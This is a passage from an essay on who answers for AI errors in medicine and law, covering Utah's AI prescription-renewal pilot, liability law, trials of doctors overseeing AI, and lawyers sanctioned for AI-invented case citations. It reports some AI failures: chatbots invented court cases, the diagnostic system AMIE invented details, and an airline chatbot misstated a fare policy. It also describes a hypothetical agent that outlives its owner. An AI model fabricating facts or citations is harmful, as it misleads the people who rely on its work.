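*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, July 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after the launch, however, Fierce Healthcare found the programme still in its first phase and reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second, whereas the agreement requires a review of every one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 9 October 2026) still listed Doctronic among four AI programmes in the state. The agreement was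 for twelve months from October 2025 and could be extended once by up to twelve more.

Mello warned that approving one use of AI in medicine quickly leads to others. Utah has since approved software from Nolla Health that writes first-time prescriptions for acne under physician oversight, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's software, by contrast, can only continue a treatment that a clinician has already chosen.

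### Suing the company

A passenger's dispute with Air Canada shows that a company can be liable for what its software tells customers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline did not give the reduction after travel.

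In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were simple, since anyone could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy. The tribunal also found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It would be harder to decide a case in which a company took care and its software still hurt someone.

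Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm caused by an employee. A hospital has to pay for a nurse's negligence even if it hired, trained and supervised her well. This applies only if the nurse did something legally wrong, and software cannot be negligent because it has no legal duties to breach. A hospital that replaced her with software could therefore leave its patients with a weaker claim. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that organisations answer for machines as they would for human assistants doing the same job. Courts would judge a machine by the standard of a competent person, and by the standard of other available machines once those machines outperform people.

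Under strict product liability, the victim can instead sue the manufacturer. She must prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that appear later through updates or learning under their control. They cannot exclude their liability to injured people by contract, so terms like Doctronic's original ones would not defeat such a claim.

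A patient may struggle to prove that an AI system is defective. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect if the patient has shown that one is likely.

The directive doesn't specify how safe AI has to be. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If renewal software makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 renewals and doctors make three, a court might hold that patients are entitled only to something at least as safe as a doctor. It might instead hold that they can expect software never to renew a drug after they have reported a clear warning sign. Manufacturers can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence.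 The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt or the executive stuck in Matthias's lift.

### Companies and insurers that accept the risk

Some manufacturers accept liability without a court ordering them to. Digital Diagnostics makes software that checks photographs taken by staff at ordinary clinics for diabetic eye disease, without a doctor having to interpret them. Its founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, argues that the makers of autonomous diagnostic systems should be liable for the systems' errors, and the company carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association took a similar position in 2019.

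In the trial that supported its 2018 approval by American regulators, the software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. It answers one question with a known error rate, so an insurer can estimate what its mistakes will cost, which helps explain why the company could accept liability. Estimating that cost is much harder for a chatbot that patients can ask about anything.

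British law sets up a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. Under an Act of 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An Act of 2024, once fully in force, will also protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a company will have to answer to regulators instead.

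Insurance works less well when one mistake can injure many people at once. Doctors' errors are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year. A faulty update to renewal software could harm thousands of patients in a week. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including WR Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

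### Making the machine a legal person

All these arrangements depend on a company that victims can find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue.

Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself, because a ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. If nobody appears in court to pay, the court can seize the ship and sell it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

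A ship can be treated as a legal person without anyone believing it is conscious, and Leibo and colleagues think the same is true of AI. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant separately. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to recognise that the local Māori regard it as an ancestor. An AI agent might be able to make contracts and face sanctions without having a right to vote.

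Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against legal personhood for AI in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They feared that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, leaving victims with a claim against something that has no money. Maritime history supports this concern. Shipowners often put each vessel into its own company to protect the rest of their assets. After the Titanic sank, its owners relied on an American law that limited their liability to about $92,000, the value of what was left of the voyage, mainly lifeboats and fares. They eventually settled for more than $600,000, still very little for about 1,500 deaths.

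A ship is a valuable object that a court can sell, but an AI agent may own nothing, and anyone with a copy of its software can start it again. Legislators could require each agent to hold money in reserve or carry insurance, which would compensate victims. But they could impose the same requirement on whoever launches the agent, without making the agent a legal person.

Leibo and colleagues could reply that nobody may know who launched an AI agent. This is the best argument for legal personhood, but it applies only to such agents. A court would still have to find the agent's servers or bank accounts, and companies would have a reason to make their own agents look ownerless. If personhood extended to ordinary chatbots, Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions might have worked.

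Legal personhood for AI would also do little to deter harm. An agent designed to make money might avoid actions that lead to fines, but its developers could change its behaviour directly. Utah's slides for the licensing board list an AI licence as one possible long-term model, with training, a "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. Withdrawing the licence could stop dangerous software from treating patients, but the company that sells it would bear the loss.

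### When the money moves but the explanation does not

The man with failing kidneys may want to know why nobody noticed, even after someone has paid him. Doctronic promised in its proposal to log every decision point in its system, so it could probably tell him which questions the software asked and why the software included the drug. A doctor who was only the named prescriber could do neither. An insurer might make an explanation less likely, because settlements often require both sides to keep quiet.

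New Zealand handles payment and explanation separately. Since 1974, a public scheme has compensated people for accidental injuries, including many caused by medical treatment, and in exchange they generally cannot sue for damages. Patients who want an explanation can complain to a Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate the doctor and refer serious cases for possible disciplinary action. Marie Bismark and colleagues (2006) studied injured patients' complaints to the commissioner and found that patients wanted better communication or changes to prevent a repeat more often than they wanted punishment. People who complain may not be typical of injured patients, but many of them wanted something compensation had not provided. A country that moved the cost of AI errors to a fund would need an official with similar powers over software companies.

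A company has little reason to fix a rare mistake if it owes at most $200 in compensation for each claim. A public fund that charged every company the same amount would have a similar problem, because careful companies would pay for careless ones.

Blame can pass to a company that has behaved badly. The prosecution over the 1987 ferry disaster collapsed because English law then required proof that a sufficiently senior individual was guilty. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation commits a crime if a gross failure in how it manages its activities causes someone's death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. A court can order a convicted organisation to publicise its conviction. If Doctronic's managers had ignored repeated reports of dangerous renewals, people could properly condemn the company as well as the managers. But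 a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defect even if it took every care to avoid it, and in that case it has done nothing to deserve condemnation.

### Should every gap be closed?

John Danaher warns in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when a machine causes harm, people who want to punish someone may find no suitable target and turn on a scapegoat. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some gaps are welcome because some choices are bad for anyone to have to make.

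When two patients with equally strong claims need the last bed in intensive care, the doctor will fail someone whatever she decides. Danaher says people cope with such choices by pretending they are not tragic, by making them and living with the distress, or by delegating them. Delegating the choice to a colleague only moves the distress to that colleague. A machine could make the choice without distress, but Danaher thinks people benefit from this only if they accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

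Danaher is right that distress is a real harm and that blaming the doctor would help neither family. But someone has to decide which factors the software uses to compare the patients, such as age, chance of survival or time spent waiting, and that person can answer for the policy as Hill's executive can for her thresholds. The hospital might also welcome the gap for worse reasons than sparing the doctor distress, such as not wanting to explain why there was only one bed.

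Danaher's argument also covers few of the tasks that companies want to automate. Renewing a drug for a man who has reported signs of kidney failure is a mistake, and a better choice was available. A company that called such a case tragic would be using the argument to avoid an ordinary complaint.

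## Can the person who signs check the machine's work? Evidence from medicine

Defenders of supervised delegation accept that a signature counts only if the signer can notice and stop a mistake. American medical regulators have largely assumed that doctors can do this with software. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, declared that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". In the same policy, the federation accepted that a doctor may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation (Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*).

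Medicine is a good place to test the assumption, because researchers can plant errors in software's advice and count how many doctors follow the incorrect advice. The results depend a lot on the task.

### Sorting mammograms

In Sweden's national breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which software decided which scans needed both radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI.

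The software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. At that rate, 1,000 women needed roughly 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. That fits the 44% cut in reading workload given in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

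Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

A programme that reads scans fewer times might miss cancers that then appear before the next screening. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but chance could explain the difference, since the data fit anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. The limit set before the trial was a 20% higher rate, so the result is good evidence that AI did not make such cancers much more common, but not that it made them rarer. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

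This is strong support for delegating triage. If a single radiologist misses a woman's cancer, the people who run the programme can tell her that they didn't send her scan to a second radiologist because this way of sorting scans finds more cancers overall. That reason is true, though it may not console her, and they can give it without reconstructing why the software gave her scan a low score.

However, the trial compared overall results with and without the software, not whether radiologists notice its errors. Radiologists who overlook some of those errors could still do better with the software than without it. Sánchez describes a smaller experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The absence of a prompt seems to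 have reassured them. The researchers had chosen unusually many difficult cases and errors, so this effect would probably lead readers to miss fewer cancers in ordinary screening, and the Swedish results suggest that the software's help outweighed any such losses there.

Some failures are invisible to any individual doctor. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When Wong and colleagues (2021) compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Because a hospital can work out these rates and a doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot, it makes more sense to hold the hospital, rather than the doctor who received the alert, accountable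 for how well a triage system works.

### Letting AI interview the patient

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by Google researchers in which a machine takes over much more of the work. The system, guardrailed AMIE, interviews patients by text message and drafts a diagnosis and plan, but only a physician may give the patient individual advice.

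AMIE first asks about the patient's symptoms and history. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that might distinguish between them. A separate program screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites anything that amounts to a diagnosis or a recommendation. When one patient asked whether her symptoms could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged her worry and explained that it could not discuss particular possibilities.

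After the interview, AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. An overseeing physician reads both alongside a transcript of the conversation, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up. The physician doesn't have to be available while the patient is typing.

The researchers tested this on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times: once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 40 clinicians who conducted interviews also had to leave all individual advice to an overseer. Twenty physicians with more experience served as overseers, without knowing whether a person or AMIE had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 physicians rated the results, and the researchers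 used AI to compare the diagnoses with the correct answers.

| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
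| Favourable rating for overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE did the delegated work well, but the overseers added little to its diagnoses. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They improved the diagnoses in more of the human-drafted cases, 12 from early-career physicians and 10 from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues note that this may partly be a statistical effect, since a very good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The independent raters also judged that the overseers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases.

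The overseers were better at correcting facts. AMIE sometimes left out or invented details, about as often as the human interviewers misremembered them. In one note it omitted a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. An overseer could find an error like this by reading the transcript on the same screen, but she has no equivalent record for checking whether the diagnosis is right.

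The setting was artificial. The actors worked from scripts with known answers, while real patients forget things, contradict themselves and may need a physical examination. The clinicians had no training in withholding advice, which physicians normally give, so their scores are a poor guide to their ordinary ability. Several overseers wanted to contact the patient directly but had no easy way to do so. The reported saving of about 40% in physicians' time is based on a comparison with full consultations in an earlier study. Google's parent company funded the research, although one co-author, Adam Rodman, has argued in a commentary with Andrew Parsons, described by UVA Research News, that doctors must still reason about treatment themselves.

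An overseer who has read the transcript can give her own reasons for the plan she approves, so this arrangement is more than a formality. But like the doctors reviewing renewals in Utah's pilot, she could miss a problem that the software's questions did not cover, however carefully she read the transcript.

### When the advice is wrong

Doctors who have learned how AI fails should be the most likely to catch its bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 such doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

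Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference materials and optional advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could see ChatGPT's real recommendations, while the other half could see recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had seen. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

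Doctors with the correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with correct advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, wrong advice lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points on average.

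The course evidently did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice, but it may still have helped them. Every doctor in the trial had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group without AI, so we cannot tell whether doctors would do better with advice that is wrong half the time or with no advice.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment on whether doctors notice that a system has become worse. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds. It was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, then 50%, and in the last round it was always wrong. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Since the AI was never right in the last round, they must have overruled it more often than not. Yet most did not recognise that the system had deteriorated. Six mentioned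 it without prompting, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked.

Some of these physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a common suggestion for preventing blind trust. In the last round they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The task was narrow, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so completely. I would therefore not conclude that thinking first is useless, but we shouldn't assume that it works.

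Wrong advice from people has a similar effect. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. It damaged both groups' diagnoses about equally. A consultant who trusts a good registrar can be misled in the same way. This supports the permissive view, because hospitals let consultants delegate despite that risk. But the registrar also answers for her own mistakes, so the consultant's ability to catch them matters less than it would with software.

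Doctors also neglect correct advice. Sánchez describes an American trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Sánchez suggests an explanation for both the mammography results and these. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that part of the scan. To check a diagnosis in a complicated case, a physician has to redo most of the reasoning, and if she could do that reliably, she would have little need for the advice. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits what happened with AMIE, where the overseers could correct facts against the transcript but struggled to improve the diagnoses. It also fits research that *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports, in which people deferred to AI more as its answers became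 harder to verify.

Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate how often doctors copy AI in practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, real patients talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers could barely tell the doctors' notes on these patients from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot, which suggests that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But similar notes do not establish that the doctors would have caught a serious error, as their signatures are supposed to guarantee.

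### When checking adds mistakes

A reviewer can err by approving a wrong output or by overruling a correct one. Discussions of oversight mostly concern wrong approvals, but wrong overrulings can do more damage when the software is accurate.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A doctor reviews them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrules 3% of the correct recommendations. She fixes 12 errors but adds about 29 new ones, which is 3% of the 980 correct recommendations. Patients end up with about 37 wrong recommendations instead of 20.

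More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The doctor in the illustration fixes as many errors as she adds when the software is wrong about 4.8% of the time. If it were wrong 10% of the time, she would fix 60 errors and add 27, so her work would make patients safer. Her checking can therefore go from helpful to harmful as the software improves, even if she works just as carefully. For it to help when only 2% of outputs are wrong, she would have to overrule fewer than about 1.2% of the correct ones.

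Some errors are more serious than others, but the calculation counts them all equally. If she stops a fatal prescription and also orders some unnecessary blood tests, her patients are much better off. In the illustration, review would be worth having if each error she fixed were at least two and a half times as harmful as each one she added. The calculation also assumes that she corrects every error she catches, but a doctor who rejects a bad diagnosis may replace it with another bad one.

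Hospitals can improve the balance by having doctors review only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software flags 100 recommendations as doubtful, including 15 of the 20 errors. If the doctor reviews only those, she fixes 9 errors and adds about 3, leaving about 14. The Swedish screening programme similarly reserved second readers for high-scoring scans. This works only if the software can reliably flag the cases it is likely to get wrong, and a patient harmed by one of the 5 errors it didn't flag will learn that no doctor reviewed her case.

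A hospital that reviews everything needs to know these rates for its own doctors and software to tell whether the person who signs is protecting patients or adding to their risks. If it knows that review makes care worse but still requires a signature so that there is someone to blame, it has created what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Keeping the ability to check

Even a doctor who can check the software today may lose that skill by relying on it. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopy at four centres in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight possible ones on the screen. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

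The Polish researchers looked instead at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for several other factors.

The doctors may have searched less hard because they were used to software doing it for them. But the researchers did not assign centres or doctors to AI at random. The later patients examined without AI may have been less likely to have adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres over those six months. The study also cannot show whether the decline lasted, or whether the doctors had lost a skill or only a habit of attention that would return with practice. The decline is worrying and worth measuring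 further, but it is weak evidence of a permanent loss.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Watching gives the operator little practice, and the operator has to take over in unusual conditions, which require more skill than before. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in this position when their autopilot disconnected.

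Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. The 19 Polish doctors learned colonoscopy without AI. A doctor who has used AI since her first week of training may have no earlier skill to lose, and a before-and-after study would not reveal the problem. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training operators, because they would so rarely have to step in.

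Losing a skill does not always matter. Few people mind that accountants are slower at long division than they used to be, because calculators are reliable and easy to replace. If colonoscopy software becomes as dependable, patients may lose little when doctors can no longer match it. But a doctor who cannot find adenomas herself cannot tell when the software has missed one. She can still answer for using a system with a good record, but not for checking its work.

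Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well doctors perform without AI, but admits that nobody yet knows how often to test or how large a decline should cause concern. Hospitals that rely on doctors' signatures have good reason to answer both questions.

### Should doctors stay in the loop?

Doctors and investors have recently criticized mandatory review for opposite reasons. In the BMJ paper *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that mandatory review shifts responsibility for AI's safety from developers to doctors and cannot reliably protect patients. Regulators want clinicians to approve AI outputs, but clinicians are already short of time and often cannot see how a system works.

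In one example, a doctor examining a patient's thyroid with ultrasound sees a harmless cyst, but the software flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the software turns out to be right. This possible liability gives her a reason to defer to the software even when she trusts her own judgment. Better training would not remove that reason, so how often doctors make mistakes when reviewing the software's work depends partly on how the law treats them.

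Other critics agree that review is often hollow. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call it more symbolic than substantive. According to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, real oversight requires clinicians to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. English courts and regulators impose similar conditions on supervising solicitors. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that these conditions may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had some knowledge, had over ten minutes for each case and were free to ignore ChatGPT.

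In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, adding a doctor to correct it usually makes the results worse. They predict that AI will be ready to work by itself in some areas of medicine by 2030.

Emanuel and colleagues' main evidence is an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI worked together, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), combining the two improved results where people were better than AI, but did worse than AI alone where AI was better. Emanuel and colleagues blame loss of skill and a tendency, especially among experts, to distrust algorithms. Their claim fits the example of the doctor who adds more errors than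 she fixes.

The argument is strongest for tasks with a clear right answer and many cases to count. It is weaker for medicine as a whole, as its authors partly admit, because most of the evidence comes from simulations and a few studies still find doctors equal or superior to AI. A system that is better on average can still be worse for particular patients, such as those with unusual symptoms, and a doctor who knows which patients these are could help them. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which uses AI in medicine, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

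John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, disagreed, asking in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, and their wishes matter. But they might change their minds if they learned that a doctor's review made an error more likely, and Whyte's question does not address whether it does.

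Toro-Tobon and Emanuel agree that a doctor's approval is a poor guarantee, and both positions make it harder to blame doctors for what they approve. If doctors cannot reliably detect errors, as the BMJ critics argue, developers and hospitals should answer for more of them. If doctors make good software worse, they should not review it at all, and someone else has to answer for everything it does. Nicholson Price, a law professor, takes a position between the two. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles for now, with training and support. In the longer term, regulators would evaluate some systems as independent tools that must be safe without constant review.

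Price's approach fits the evidence best, because the ability to check varies widely from task to task. A doctor can check a letter against her memory of the consultation, or a note against its transcript. She is much less able to check a diagnosis that required more knowledge than she has. A rule that requires the same signature for all of these tasks treats them as equally safe to delegate.

### A trial that would settle it

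Most existing trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. To test whether review protects patients, researchers would need to randomly assign real patients to one of four groups: AI alone, AI with a doctor who reviews every output, AI with a doctor who reviews only doubtful outputs, or ordinary care. They would also need to count harm to patients instead of how often doctors and software agree.

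Breast screening is close to being ready for AI to read scans alone. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists did (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But radiologists still met to decide what to do about suspicious scans, so no woman's care depended on the software alone.

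In the illustration, 2% of recommendations are wrong without review and 3.7% are wrong with it. The trial would need roughly 1,500 patients per group to detect that difference reliably. If only one wrong recommendation in twenty caused serious harm, it would need about 30,000 per group to detect a difference in serious harm. The Swedish mammography trial had more than 50,000 per group.

Researchers should also vary how long doctors have for each case, because review that is useless at ninety seconds may be useful at ten minutes. They could plant occasional errors and intercept them before they reached a patient, much as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Testing the doctors without AI at the start and again after a year or two would show whether they were losing the ability to check its work.

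If fewer patients were harmed when a doctor reviewed the AI's work than when the AI worked alone, hospitals would have good reason to require a doctor's signature and to give the doctor enough time to review the work properly. If more patients were harmed with review, a hospital that still wanted a signature would need a different justification, such as patients' wish to have a doctor who can explain their treatment. It would also have to tell those patients that the doctor's review made them less safe.

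## Does a signature make the reasons one's own? Evidence from lawyers and judges

Patients want a doctor to review software's work mainly so that someone catches its mistakes. A court also owes the losing side an explanation of why it lost. If software wrote that explanation and a judge merely signed it, the reasons could be correct yet have played no part in her decision. On the permissive view, a judge who reads a draft and adopts it answers for it as fully as if she had written it. People who think that some acts must be done in person reply that she must do the reasoning herself.

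Lawyers also sign work they did not do, and since 2023 courts have often had to decide who answers when AI did it badly.

### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers representing a client against an airline relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. One had done the research, and the other had signed the brief without reading the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

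The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Frederick Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reconsidered his housing application. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister instructed by Haringey Law Centre, wrote and signed his grounds of claim, which cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to provide temporary housing, when it only permits this.

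In February 2025 the council's solicitor reported that he could not find the cases. Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre, repeatedly asked Forey for copies but never got them. Forey instead drafted a reply that dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors". Hussain forwarded it to her supervisor, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe. He did not find out whether the cases existed before telling her to change "me" to "we" and "I" to "we" and send the reply as the law centre's own.

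One judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. In June, two High Court judges considered whether to go further. Forey denied using AI but could not explain where the cases came from. The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt of court. They did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because others might have failed to train and supervise her. Her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision. The judges referred her to the barristers' regulator and asked it to look into her supervisors as well.

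The judges referred Amadigwe to the Solicitors Regulation Authority over his weak response to the council's warning and the steps he had taken to check that Forey was competent. They cleared Hussain completely. She had sent the "cosmetic errors" email, so she could easily have become a moral crumple zone, but the law centre's notes and internal emails showed that she had done what her supervisor told her to do.

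The same judges dealt with a man who was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. He had researched the law himself using AI, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations put to the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge who was reading it. The client accepted responsibility and tried to absolve his solicitor. The court still referred the solicitor to his regulator, because checking the law was the solicitor's job and the client could not relieve him of that duty by accepting the blame.

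The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone who did, just as they must check a trainee's work. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply, and said the court would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

### Why courts could hold lawyers to account

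*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had recorded 2,334 cases involving AI-invented material by late November 2026. Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves. Charlotin's quarterly figures fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 376 in the third quarter, which he attributes largely to better AI. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom.

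Penalties have become heavier for some lawyers. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, on 24 November 2026. She had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. When a federal judge ordered her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of other cases. She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her in person. He fined her $7,500 but did not hold her client in contempt. The suspension also covered her neglect of other clients, which in one case led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment, so it is a poor guide to how severely courts punish false citations alone.

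Judges also distinguish between lawyers who sign or file the same document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached their professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it.

Accountability worked in these cases because lawyers had a clear duty to check, checking was easy, and the penalty fell on an identifiable person who could lose their licence. Anyone can search for an English judgment in the National Archives' free database, and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to do so. The people who signed could have caught the errors in minutes, so they could hardly claim that they lacked knowledge or control.

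An invented case is also strong evidence that nobody on the signer's side opened the case before filing. Courts will lose that evidence as software stops inventing cases. An unread brief full of real citations looks exactly like one a lawyer spent a day on, so the falling numbers do not establish that lawyers are reading more carefully. AI can also make mistakes that are much harder to spot, including what Hicks describes as arguments that quietly hurt the client. Finding one may require redoing the legal analysis, just as checking a difficult diagnosis requires redoing the diagnosis.

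### Judges, clerks and two withdrawn rulings

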